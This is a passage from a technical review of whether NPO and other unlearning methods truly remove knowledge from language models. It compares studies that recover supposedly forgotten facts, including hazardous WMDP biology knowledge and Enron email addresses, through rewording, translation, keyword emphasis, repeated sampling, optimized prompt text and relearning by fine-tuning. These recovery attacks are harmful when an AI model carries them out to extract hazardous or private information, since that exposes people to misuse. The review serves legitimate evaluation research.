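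Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, applied the method to NPO. Their score runs from 0 (the knowledge is intact) to 1 (it is as absent as in the retrained model). They first split each TOFU answer into an opening and a fact, for instance "The author's full name is" and "Hsiao Yun-Hwa". They then fed the original model the full text and recorded the probability it assigned to each token of the fact.

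In the first stage, they copied hidden states from the retrained model into the original, one layer at a time, at the positions where the model predicts the fact. The retrained model's states carry no knowledge of the forgotten authors, so the fact becomes less likely. The average drop in log-probability at a layer, Δ₁, shows how much the original model's knowledge matters there. In the second stage, they did the same with hidden states from the unlearned model, which gives a drop of Δ₂. If unlearning erased the fact, Δ₂ should be about as large as Δ₁. If the fact is intact, Δ₂ should be close to zero. The score for one question is

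score = Σ Δ₁ · clip(Δ₂ / Δ₁, 0, 1) / Σ Δ₁

where the sums run over the layers with a Δ₁ above 0.05, and "clip" keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. The score for a model is the average over all the questions.

The original model might supply the fact itself, but it has the same chance to do so in both stages, so the score depends on the difference between the unlearned and retrained models. Lee and colleagues also checked the score on models trained without part of the forget set. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.15 when trained without a tenth of the set and 0.50 when trained without half. They then tested 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it, and a cutoff of 0.77 separated the two groups best.

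They also found that the logit lens can miss facts that patching detects. One example was an author's genre, historical fiction, in a model trained to prefer "I don't know" over the forgotten answer. The logit lens score was 0.80, which suggests that most of the fact was gone, but the similar score based on patching was 0.21. At layer 13, copying from the retrained model lowered the log-probability by 1.30, compared with only 0.30 when copying from the unlearned model. The original model's later layers could still use a state that the output layer alone could not decode.

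Lee and colleagues trained 150 unlearned models on TOFU's 10% task, using eight methods with various settings on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. For each method, they chose the settings that best combined forgetting, privacy and utility, and then measured the depth of the unlearning:

| Method | What the training does | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Copies the original model's predictions with the forgotten token marked down | 0.871 |
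| AltPO | Favours a made-up alternative answer | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | Lowers the answer's probability, with no comparison to the original model | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Favours "I don't know" over the forgotten answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Pushes hidden states towards a random direction | 0.667 |
| NPO | Lowers the answer's probability relative to the original model | 0.619 |
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | 0.515 |
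| IdkNLL | Trains on "I don't know" as the answer | 0.251 |

NPO and SimNPO both score below the cutoff of 0.77, so some of the knowledge was still readable in these models. But both score much closer to the retrained model than to the original, which is some of the better evidence that NPO changes more than the output. Ordinary training on "I don't know" also stops a model from giving the answer, but it scored only 0.251.

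The depth score also depends on the training settings. When Lee and colleagues included depth in the criteria for choosing them, the best learning rate for NPO rose from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and its depth score rose by 0.199 to about 0.82, which is above the cutoff, with the same loss function. They also ranked the methods overall at the originally chosen settings. Adding depth to the ranking criteria moved SimNPO up to second place and NPO down to third, while AltPO stayed first.

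A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. If unlearning has scrambled a hidden state, copying it into the original model will also make the fact less likely, so the score will rise as it would for real erasure. The score is capped at 1, so it cannot show that unlearning has gone too far. UNDIAL had the highest depth score but scored only 0.09 on tests of whether an outsider could identify the forget set, where NPO scored 0.88 and a score of 1 matches the retrained model.

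The depth score and the residual information that Goel and colleagues measured both suggest that SimNPO removes more knowledge than NPO. Yet in the relearning test on TOFU, the SimNPO model recovered about three-fifths of what it had lost, while the NPO model recovered only a fifth. The studies used different settings, which may explain the conflict. The amount of knowledge left in a hidden state may also be a poor predictor of how quickly fine-tuning restores that knowledge.

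### Neurons that push against the answer

Unlearning could also leave unchanged the neurons that favour an answer and train others to oppose it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this pattern in models that had unlearned facts about celebrities, such as which country Donald Trump is from. The questions came from the FaithUn benchmark, and the models had learned the answers in pretraining. One of the methods tested was NPO with a retain loss.

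They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation, h, by the slope of the answer's probability, P, with respect to that activation:

A = h · ∂P/∂h

A positive influence value means the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative value means it makes the answer less likely. Unlearning should weaken the positive influences if it erases a fact, and strengthen the negative ones if it hides the fact. In a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank for the methods tested, including NPO. The researchers call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" and conclude that the methods mostly hide knowledge.

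However, the measure could give this result even if no neuron took on a new role. The slope depends on how likely the answer already is. For a one-token answer with probability p, the slope of p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. Positive and negative influences can therefore both grow many times over when unlearning makes a near-certain answer less certain. Yang and colleagues counted only decreases in positive influence and increases in negative influence, so growth on both sides would look like hiding. They did see positive influences grow too, in the model unlearned with gradient difference.

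Their retraining tests are more favourable to NPO. They kept only the forgotten questions that the unlearned model got wrong, trained it on a tenth or three-tenths of them, and tested it on the rest. In another test, they trained it on 1,000 general instructions instead. Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33%:

| Model | After 10% of the questions | After 30% of the questions | After general instructions |
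|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.2, gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, NPO | 23.3% | 47.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, gradient ascent | 52.6% | 66.7% | 63.6% |

All the models start at 0% because the test leaves out every question they had answered correctly. A rise to 18% is therefore not a sign of recovered knowledge, since random guessing would score higher. Only the Qwen model trained on 30% of the questions did better than chance after NPO. These figures are the highest accuracy reached at any of several learning rates, so the weak recovery after NPO is more notable.

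However, the forget set had only about 33 questions, so each percentage is based on few answers. It is also unclear whether NPO would do as well elsewhere. Yang and colleagues left NPO out of their TOFU results because the model tended to collapse.

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) propose a test for pretraining facts that doesn't need a retrained model. (The Peleg cited for *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* is a different person.) They compare a model's hidden states for a question that names a concept and for the same question with the name removed. Across many questions, they expect the differences between the two states to point in similar directions if the model knows the concept and to scatter if it doesn't.

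In ten models, the differences pointed in more similar directions for questions about Harry Potter than for questions about TOFU's invented authors, which the models had never seen. But the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions cover at least five authors. The authors' names alone could make the TOFU differences vary more in direction.

Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods, including NPO with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model. Models with more scatter were harder to attack with examples placed in the prompt (a rank correlation of −0.51). For other attacks, the relationship was sometimes reversed. The correlation pools all five methods, so it does not show how much knowledge NPO itself removed.

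### Present but not necessarily used

A probe or a patch can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model would ever use it. Models that have not gone through unlearning also fail to use some of the information they contain. For example, a probe can find the right answer in a model's hidden state even when the model gives a made-up one. In patching, the original model's later layers turn the state copied from the unlearned model into an answer. The unlearned model's own later layers are different and may be unable to do the same.

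If a model's hidden states contain more information about a forgotten fact than a retrained model's do, some of that information is still in the weights, even if the model never states it. For NPO, the patching scores best meet this standard because they concern the facts themselves and use a retrained model as the control.

The risk depends partly on what someone needs to recover the knowledge. Patching an unlearned model requires the original model, which would already answer the question. Training a probe of the kind used in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* requires most of the forgotten answers. These methods are therefore more useful to a developer checking a model before release than to someone who has only the unlearned weights.

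## Do rephrased questions and repeated sampling draw the facts out?

Someone who can only send questions to an unlearned model can ask for a fact in other words, in another language or many times. Rounding the model's weights, fine-tuning it or reading its hidden states requires more access. If the model gives a fact that the question did not reveal and that it could not have guessed, it still held that fact in a form it could use. A probe cannot show that the model could use the fact.

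### Why the wording might matter

TOFU states each fact in one question with one answer, and the NPO loss covers only that pair, so training the model doesn't directly target its answers to rephrased questions. Whether the forgetting carries over to a rephrased question depends on how much the model's processing of the two questions overlaps. If unlearning mainly changes how the model processes one phrasing, another phrasing may still draw out the fact. The model may also state the fact in different words, since the squeezing effect can move probability from the recorded answer to a paraphrase.

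Rewording also makes questions harder for the original model, which matters when judging how much an unlearned model has recovered. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) had a GPT model reword each TOFU question once while keeping the answer the same. On the 1% task, the original 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model answered 82.5% of the forget questions correctly in their original wording and 50.0% when reworded. On the 10% task, its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 67.0%. An unlearned model that answers half of the reworded questions on the 1% task may therefore have kept everything that the original could show on that test.

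Choi and colleagues included one method based on the NPO loss, a version trained to resist relearning, but they report no results for it on reworded questions. The effect of rewording varied widely among other methods. On the 1% task, rewording raised accuracy on the forget questions from 8% to 37% for a method called PDU, but only from near zero to 1.5% for their own method.

A reworded question can also reveal the answer. In one example, a question about an author's gender became one about how she classifies "herself."

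### Translation and English rewording

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, by Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), is the largest test of wording. It covers 174 combinations of language and script, and 25 types of English paraphrase, including a control that leaves the question unchanged. It tests SimNPO but not NPO. The models have about 3 to 4 billion parameters, and each has a retrained model for comparison.

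The main measure is the probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for length. From this, Skow and colleagues calculate how much of the original model's advantage over the retrained one is left:

R = (p_unlearned − p_retrained) / (p_original − p_retrained)

If the original model gives the answer a probability of 0.85, the retrained model 0.15 and the unlearned model 0.25, then R is (0.25 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15), or about 14%. Unlearning stopped once it had closed about 95% of the gap in the language used for training, so neither weak forgetting nor collapse should distort the comparison much.

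After a model learned the facts in one language and unlearned them in the same language with SimNPO, 2.8% of the gap remained in that language. This rose to 9.0% when the question was in another language and the answer in the original one, and to 18.2% when both were in another language. In the worst language for each model, that last figure averaged 49.2%.

These percentages are relative to different starting amounts. Learning the facts had raised the answer's probability by an average of 0.82 in the training language, by 0.47 when only the question was translated, and by 0.09 when the answer was translated too. A large percentage left in a distant language may therefore be little usable knowledge.

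The 9.0% figure is quite favourable to SimNPO. The method closed 91% of the gap for questions in languages it had never trained on, so it did more than block the original wording. The questions that gained most from the original learning also tended to lose most in the unlearning, with a rank correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 when only the question was translated. The gain and the loss both include the original model's score, which pushes the correlation up.

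A test with Hindi suggests the opposite. Skow and colleagues ran unlearning with questions in either native script or Roman letters, and with answers always in native script. SimNPO raised the loss on the answer by 6.05 nats more when the test question used the same script as the unlearning questions. In one example from this test, which also covered RMU, unlearning with Roman-letter questions cut the answer's probability from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Roman letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in native script.

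The two scripts spell the same Hindi sentence, so a method that had erased the fact should have affected both. But 6.05 nats is only the difference in forgetting between the scripts, so it doesn't rule out that the answer also became much less likely in the other script. Training also stopped after a fixed 100 updates instead of continuing until the gap had closed, so these models may have forgotten less than those in the main test.

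For English rewording, Skow and colleagues compared pairs of paraphrases of the same question and recorded which one left the correct answer more likely. The paraphrases that did best after SimNPO often changed how the question asked for the information:

| Type of change | Wins before SimNPO | Wins after SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Information moved between clauses | 54.5% | 58.8% |
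| Statement, question or command form | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Common synonym | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Word order | 37.6% | 41.7% |

Modal-verb changes ranked first, but they had won even more often before unlearning, so much of their lead reflects questions that were easy for the original model. Only 28 questions had a paraphrase of this type. The next two types gained about four points each, which is weak evidence that they get around SimNPO in particular.

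This ranking compares paraphrases with one another, whereas the translation results measure the gap to the retrained model. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether translation recovers more than English rewording.

### The form in which the model first learned the facts

Unlearning seems to leave more behind when a model has learned the same fact in several forms. Skow and colleagues also trained models on the facts in six languages, then used SimNPO to unlearn them in three. In the other three languages, between 25% and 54% of the gap remained on average, depending on the model and the set of languages, compared with 18.2% for models that had learned the facts in one language. The comparison is rough because the languages differ, but the direction makes sense, since a model taught a fact directly in Japanese would rely less on what it learned in English.

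The effect also appears in written answers. After SimNPO unlearning in English only, a judge found that these six-language models still gave the complete forgotten information in 55% of their answers. Unlearning in all six languages reduced this to 14% but raised the share of gibberish answers from 3% to 17%.

Training a model to forget one wording of a fact may work even less well for facts from pretraining, because the model has usually seen them in many wordings. Choi and colleagues' results for the original model support this. Rewording the questions lowered its accuracy on the retained invented authors from 90.0% to 56.8%, but only from 81.4% to 77.0% on real authors and from 80.3% to 79.5% on general facts. The model had learned about the invented authors from one set of sentences and the other facts from pretraining. TOFU may therefore understate how much rewording would recover from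 a model made to forget something it learned in pretraining.

### Suppression and collapse in political narratives

Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tested NPO itself on material from pretraining, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. They targeted two political narratives rather than single facts. One is that NATO expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine, and the other is that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. For the forget set, they collected answers in which a model presented the narrative as credible.

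They then asked about the narrative less directly. Some questions attributed it to commentators, and others asked the model to compare it with a rival explanation. The forget set contained only answers to direct questions, so the indirect questions test whether the forgetting extends beyond them.

A model that writes nonsense no longer repeats the narrative, which could look like success. Makovska and Fletcher therefore scored each model as

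score = s · (1 − g)²

where s is the proportional fall in answers that endorse the narrative and g is the share of answers that are empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. If endorsements fall by 75% and 10% of the answers are unusable, the score is 0.61. They used a small sample of questions to choose the best stage of training for each model, because early stages had changed little and late ones often produced broken text.

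NPO scored 0.49 on the NATO narrative and 0.50 on the Taiwan narrative, with 3.5% and 1.0% of its answers unusable. These figures imply that endorsements fell by about 53% and 51% across all questions, compared with 55% and 57% on direct questions alone. Most of the effect therefore carried over to indirect questions, and unusable answers explain little of it.

The averages combine very different results across languages. On the Taiwan narrative, NPO cut Gemma's endorsements in English from 57 to 3 out of 150 answers, but Qwen's endorsements in Traditional Chinese rose from 64 to 88. Makovska and Fletcher ran unlearning and tests separately in each language, so these figures do not show whether forgetting in one language carries over to another. An automatic classifier labeled the answers. When it marked an answer as an endorsement, a human annotator had judged the narrative to be dominant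 in 74% of cases.

The answers suggest that the models retained the narrative but changed how they presented it. When asked to compare the two explanations of the war, Gemma after NPO replied that Russia chose to invade and "falsely claimed NATO expansion was the reason." The model must still contain the claim to reject it. Makovska and Fletcher likewise interpret their results as a shift in the models' explanations rather than evidence of erasure.

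### Emphasizing words in the question

Forgotten answers can also return when a prompt draws attention to certain words in the question, as Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*. This is a different group from the ones that proposed NPO and tested rounding. They worked out which words mattered by deleting each word from the question in turn and measuring how much less likely the answer became:

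C(word) = log P(answer | full question) − log P(answer | question without the word)

with the log-probability averaged over the answer's tokens. They did this on the original model, then added a short instruction to the unlearned model's prompt to focus on some of the most important words. The unlearned model always wrote its most likely answer, with no random sampling. For comparison, they also drew several random answers to the unchanged question.

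The recovery rate is the share of supposedly forgotten answers that came back, according to another language model acting as judge:

| Method and test | News | Books | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with GDR, repeated sampling | 53.8% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| NPO with GDR, keyword emphasis | 73.1% | 26.5% | 48.6% |
| NPO with KLR, repeated sampling | 39.1% | 7.7% | 36.3% |
| NPO with KLR, keyword emphasis | 69.2% | 28.2% | 39.6% |

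In the News results, a small change to the prompt made the right answer the model's first choice for about seven in ten of the forgotten questions. But Zhang, Qian and colleagues tried different subsets of the important words for each question. Four words have 15 non-empty subsets, so the model may get many chances to answer correctly.

Guessing matters most on WMDP, where the questions are multiple-choice. Three random picks among four options include the right one 58% of the time, which is more than either NPO model recovered. The study has no retrained model for measuring how often the same procedure would produce a correct answer by chance. News answers such as a pay rise of 6.5% are harder to guess, but the model retrained without the articles also answers some News questions correctly, so part of the recovery there may be guessing too.

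Zhang, Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on the words that support the right answer. For NPO with GDR on News, the important words stayed largely the same in 81% of cases where the model still answered correctly, and in 24% of cases where it had forgotten. But they measured how important each word was to whichever answer the model gave. A different answer will often depend on different words, so some of this drop would occur even if disrupted focus did not cause the forgetting.

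As training with NPO and KLR continued, emphasis recovered fewer answers, but the model gave more irrelevant or nonsensical responses.

### Asking many times

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an answer that never appears under greedy decoding may appear now and then in ordinary use. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, propose measuring this by the best score among k sampled answers:

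leak@k = E[ max(S₁, …, S_k) ]

Each S is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten information one answer reveals, and E is the average over repeated draws. If an answer either gives the fact or does not, and does so with probability p, then

leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an unlearned model gives a fact with probability 0.03. A single sample will usually miss it, but if we draw 64 samples, the chance that they all miss it is 0.97⁶⁴, or about 14%, so the fact appears at least once about 86% of the time.

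NPO models score high on leak@64. On TOFU, the NPO model scores 75.9, compared with 84.3 for the original model. On MUSE News, the scores are 90.9 and 96.4. Someone who asked 64 times would therefore get nearly as much from the unlearned model as from the original, if they could recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

NPO could have changed the models substantially and still left gaps this small. If it cut a fact's probability per sample from 0.90 to 0.05, the chance of the fact appearing at least once in 64 samples would fall only from almost 100% to 96%.

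High scores can also come from guessing. A retrained model that guesses the right answer 1% of the time has a leak@64 of 47%, and one that guesses it 10% of the time scores almost 100%. A model could easily guess an author's genre or home country that often.

Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example of this. A MUSE News question asks for the new number of a Polish bus route to Hel that used to be 666, and the answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, the NPO model wrote an irrelevant fragment about debris, but one of its 64 samples began with "669". The retrained model, which had never trained on the article, also failed under greedy decoding and gave 669 in one of its 64 samples. A number close to 666 is an easy guess, so the NPO model's success here is not evidence that it had kept the fact. The same caution applies to the scores of 75.9 and 90.9.

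The tokens after the first may be more informative. Reisizadeh and colleagues show a case where greedy decoding always avoids the first token of a forgotten answer, but once random sampling picks that token, the model completes the rest with high confidence. One would expect this if unlearning had lowered the probability of one token and left the rest of the answer intact. A retrained model given the same first token would be a useful control, because it should continue with much lower confidence unless the ending is easy to predict.

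### Why passing these tests does not show removal

If rewording a question or sampling repeatedly brings a fact back, this shows that the model kept the fact only if a model retrained without it almost never gives the same answer. SimNPO's translation results come closest to meeting this standard because they include a retrained control. NPO's keyword results and leak@64 scores also suggest that the model kept the facts, but they need the same comparison.

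A model can pass every such test and still contain the facts. Testers can try only some of the possible wordings, and developers can train against the ones they expect. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method does something similar by sampling answers during training and adding the most revealing ones to the forget set. On TOFU, a model trained this way leaked almost nothing in 128 tries. A model that had never learned the facts would probably guess a few of them in that many, so a score near zero may mean that the model has learned to avoid the right answers.

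Sampling is also likely to miss very improbable answers. If a model gives an answer with a probability of one in a million, 64 samples have about a 0.006% chance of including it, and it would take roughly 700,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. This limit is particularly relevant to NPO, which can push the probability of a recorded answer much lower than one in a million.

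## Does NPO remove more than other unlearning methods do?

Since removal can be partial, some unlearning methods may remove more knowledge than others. Researchers can test this by running the same recovery attack on models unlearned with different methods. The attack should recover the least from the model that has lost the most. In some of these comparisons, it has recovered the least from the NPO model.

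In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning differs fundamentally from the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They concluded that unlearning, like safety training, mostly obscures knowledge, but they also wrote that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning."

### Slower recovery of hazardous knowledge

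Their tests used the model Zephyr-7B and the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. The original model answered 64.4% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They counted the most probable of the four options as the model's answer, so writing a refusal could not lower its score.

One study compared NPO, RMU and direct preference optimization (DPO). It combined NPO with ordinary training on retained data because NPO alone had badly damaged the model in pilot runs. RMU disturbs the model's activations. DPO, included to represent safety training, taught the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer.

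| Measurement | NPO | DPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology accuracy after unlearning or safety training | 29.5% | 27.9% | 29.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 52.7% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 47.4% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| Best accuracy at any layer, by logit lens | 38.6% | 48.2% | 31.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), originally 58.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% | 57.1% |

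The NPO, DPO and RMU models all started with accuracy close to chance, so the comparison is fairly even. Five forget-set examples restored about 51% of the accuracy lost to NPO, 81% of that lost to DPO and 94% of that lost to RMU. Ten retain-set examples restored 66%, 80% and 92%, respectively.

Three other techniques brought NPO back to 40–46%, DPO to 49–51%, and RMU to 54–65%. One removed certain directions from the activations, another added optimized text to the prompt, and the third deleted a small share of the weights.

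The methods rank differently under the logit lens. RMU had the lowest accuracy on this test but recovered the most after fine-tuning, so a low logit-lens score is weak evidence of removal for both NPO and RMU.

### Depth or damage?

NPO also lowered general knowledge, so some of its resistance may come from general damage. After fine-tuning on five forget-set examples, the NPO model scored 53.3% on MMLU, which is about 85% of the original model's margin over chance. If its biology knowledge had declined by the same proportion, with no additional loss of hazardous knowledge, it would have scored about 59% on the WMDP questions. It scored 47.4%, so by this rough calculation, general damage explains about 6 of the 17 points lost.

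For DPO, general damage explains the whole shortfall. The DPO model scored 51.2% on MMLU after the same fine-tuning, so the calculation predicts about 56% on biology, and the model reached 57.3%. DPO did more general damage than NPO, yet fine-tuning recovered more of the hazardous knowledge from the DPO model. This is a good argument for the "deep" reading, but MMLU covers 57 subjects and the unlearning targeted biology, so damage to ordinary biology knowledge may have been worse than the average. A separate score for MMLU's biology questions would be a better measure.

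The training settings also differed. Łucki and colleagues chose the best settings they found for each method, so NPO had ten times DPO's learning rate and trained for three epochs instead of two. NPO therefore probably changed the model's weights more than DPO did, and a larger change may take more fine-tuning to undo, regardless of which loss function produced it.

NPO and RMU also used different data, which complicates the comparison. For both unlearning and recovery, NPO used multiple-choice questions that a GPT-4 model had written from scientific papers, while RMU used ordinary text. Training on multiple-choice questions should have made recovery easier for NPO, which makes its lower score more notable. But NPO had also trained the model against the correct option in the test's format, so some of the forgetting may be specific to that format.

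NPO's lead was also less consistent than the main results suggest. When the questions came in the model's chat format, optimized text in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.4% for NPO but only 47.8% for DPO. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, five forget-set examples brought both NPO and DPO to 40.0% and RMU to 41.7%, close to the original model's 42.6%. Łucki and colleagues treat the cybersecurity results as less stable because the original model had less knowledge to remove.

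The more serious problem for the "deep" reading is that all three models regained their original biology accuracy when fine-tuned on more data. This data was 1,000 examples from the retain set, which covers general biology and excludes the hazardous material. The study did not include a retrained model or give the original model the same fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from practice with biology questions. But such practice is very unlikely to teach a model enough specialist facts to gain 35 points.

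The optimized prompt text supports the same conclusion. A single piece of text, developed on six questions, raised the NPO model's accuracy across the whole test from 29.5% to 46.0% without changing the weights. One text cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the model must still have held much of the knowledge in a usable form.

### A comparison with the retrained model

Tests on invented facts give better evidence for removal, because a retrained model is available for comparison. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested NPO, RMU and gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain loss) on TOFU. (This Choi is not the one cited for *SAUL*.) The paper mainly studied the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights.

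AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts each weight separately. A spectral update treats a weight matrix as a whole. It first splits the gradient matrix G into separate directions and their strengths:

G = UΣVᵀ

U and V contain the directions and Σ contains the strengths. The update then leaves out the strengths:

ΔW = −ηUVᵀ

where η is the learning rate. If the gradient is a hundred times stronger in one direction than in another, the update still moves equally far in both. Calculating this exactly at every step would take too long, so the team used an optimizer called SOAP that approximates it.

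After unlearning TOFU's 10% forget set, each model went through fine-tuning on a random tenth of that set, or 40 question-answer pairs. The team tracked extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can recite the rest:

extraction strength = 1 − k/L

L is the length of the answer in tokens, and k is the earliest position from which the model's most likely tokens match the rest of the answer. If a model reproduces a 20-token answer from the fifth token onwards, its score is 0.75.

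NPO finished with the lowest extraction strength of the three methods under both kinds of update. With spectral updates, it stayed close to the retrained model throughout. Most relearning tests of NPO don't include a retrained model for comparison. These results agree with the earlier TOFU experiment, in which an NPO model regained only a fifth of what it had lost.

Damage to the model does not obviously explain this result. With AdamW, the 1-billion-parameter NPO model had a utility of 0.59 after unlearning, compared with 0.61 for the original model, 0.56 for RMU and 0.45 for gradient difference. The 3-billion-parameter NPO model lost equally little utility.

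However, extraction strength counts only the recorded wording, and a model may still produce close paraphrases after NPO. Relearning may also be slow only because NPO has made the recorded answer so improbable. Asking about withheld facts and accepting any correct wording would test removal more directly.

The advantage also does not extend to knowledge from pretraining. Choi and colleagues tested the same methods on RWKU's famous people and on WMDP. The table gives accuracy in percent. Lower accuracy means more forgetting in the first and third columns, and higher accuracy is better in the other two.

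| Model | RWKU: target people | RWKU: related knowledge | WMDP biology | MMLU after WMDP unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1 | 81.9 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Gradient difference | 11.3 | 56.6 | 29.2 | 45.3 |
| RMU | 10.4 | 45.6 | 30.8 | 53.9 |
| NPO | 32.5 | 75.2 | 51.2 | 54.2 |
| NPO with spectral updates | 20.3 | 73.3 | 40.9 | 55.8 |

Ordinary NPO produced the least forgetting on both benchmarks, although it also did much less harm to related knowledge on RWKU. On WMDP, it left biology accuracy at 51.2%, whereas Łucki and colleagues lowered it to 29.5% using NPO on the same base model. A single rank for NPO therefore hides a lot of variation between NPO models. The relearning test covered only TOFU, so it does not show whether the hazardous knowledge that disappeared from the outputs would have returned.

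### An attack that recovered almost nothing

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, report a result that looks even more favourable to NPO. They trained language models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from Enron's archive, then on Wikipedia text until the models gave fewer of the addresses. For their attack, they had the model guess addresses and fine-tuned it on the 50 guesses to which it assigned the highest probability. The attack used no real addresses as training data.

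On GPT-2 Medium, an older and very small model, the attack raised the number of correct addresses from 42 to 63 out of 100. A matching model that had never seen these addresses got 13 right both before and after the same fine-tuning. A few correct guesses are expected because the addresses often resemble the names, but the attack's gain depended on the model having seen the addresses.

The team then used NPO in place of the Wikipedia training, at two strengths. After the milder version, the attack raised the average number of correct addresses over three runs from 71.0 to 71.3. After the stronger version, the number stayed at 32.0 in every run.

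This does not by itself show that NPO removed the forgotten addresses, because the attack is poorly suited to NPO. It trains the model on answers to which the model already assigns high probability, and NPO lowers the probability of the correct answers. The selected guesses would then mostly be wrong or be addresses that NPO had not suppressed, and training on them would do little to restore the forgotten ones.

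The attack also fails in a case without NPO. When Li and colleagues replaced the real addresses with random strings, continued training on other text reduced correct answers to 1%, and the attack did not raise that figure. The attack seems to depend on a visible link between the name and the address, so its failure does not reliably show that a model has lost the information.

The NPO models also still gave many of the addresses without any attack. Even the stronger version got 32 right, compared with 13 for the model that had never seen them, so some of the knowledge was clearly still there.

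The NPO experiment did not include a harder test, in which the models would be fine-tuned on other people's real addresses. In the main experiment, training GPT-2 Medium on 50 such addresses raised the number of correct test addresses to 66.3, slightly more than the attack with guesses achieved. Li and colleagues describe their NPO result as a boundary of their attack and do not claim that it shows general resistance.

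### The order changes with the test

Other comparisons do not put NPO first. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, ran NPO, SimNPO and several other methods with the default settings of a shared software package. They also included PDU, which treats damage to retained knowledge as a constraint, and their own method, BLADE, which makes the model uncertain about forgotten answers up to a fixed limit. These are the results for TOFU's 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model:

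| Model | Probability of the forgotten answer | Word overlap with the forgotten answer | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| RMU | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Gradient difference | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| PDU | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| BLADE | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.59 |

RMU came closest to the retrained model overall, while NPO lost a third of its utility. In one adversarial test, a short instruction pressed the model to answer. When 10% of the data had to be forgotten, NPO gave the forgotten answer in 2.0% of cases, compared with 10.9% for RMU and 2.6% for both PDU and BLADE. But when only 1% had to be forgotten, NPO's rate was 22.5% and BLADE's was 2.5%. NPO's lower utility on the 10% task may partly explain its low rate there, since a model that answers badly in general also reveals less.

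SimNPO caused hardly any forgetting at these settings. This is weak evidence about the method, because SimNPO had come very close to the retrained model on TOFU's forget-quality test in Fan and colleagues' work, and it ranked above NPO when tested with activation patching. A ranking based on default settings partly reflects how well those settings suit each method.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also ran a relearning test, but only on BLADE and PDU, the two methods that had most thoroughly stopped the model from giving the answers it was meant to forget. One pass of fine-tuning on the forget set cut the combined score for forgetting and utility by an average of 69% for BLADE and 61% for PDU. These drops do not show how much knowledge the models had kept, because the fine-tuning supplied the answers and the test had no retrained model as a control. They do show that a good score before fine-tuning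 is a poor guide to the score afterwards.

### From a better rank to removal

An unlearned model can rank above another without matching the retrained model more closely. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also used KnowUndo, a benchmark that includes copyrighted text, and had a language model rate how much forgotten information each answer revealed, from 0 to 2. The retrained model scored 0.96, presumably because many answers are partly guessable. NPO scored 0.77 and SimNPO 0.05, although SimNPO answered questions about retained material almost as well as the retrained model did.

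SimNPO ranks far ahead of NPO on that measure, but its score is so far below the retrained model's that it has probably learned to avoid the right answers.

Resistance to fine-tuning is more informative, but it can mean only that the knowledge takes more fine-tuning to recover. Researchers can test for this by adding more fine-tuning data that still excludes the answers. If part of the knowledge is gone, accuracy should level off below where it was before unlearning.

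The NPO model that Łucki and colleagues trained did not level off in this way, and regained its original accuracy after 1,000 examples. NPO made recovery only slightly harder, since a language model can easily write 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The TOFU result makes partial removal more plausible, because the retrained model provides a proper baseline. But Choi and colleagues report results for only one fine-tuning set size, 40 pairs, and those pairs came from the forget set. Their results don't show whether the NPO model would still match the retrained one after longer training on data that excluded the tested facts.

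## Is the loss at fault, or the way it is trained?

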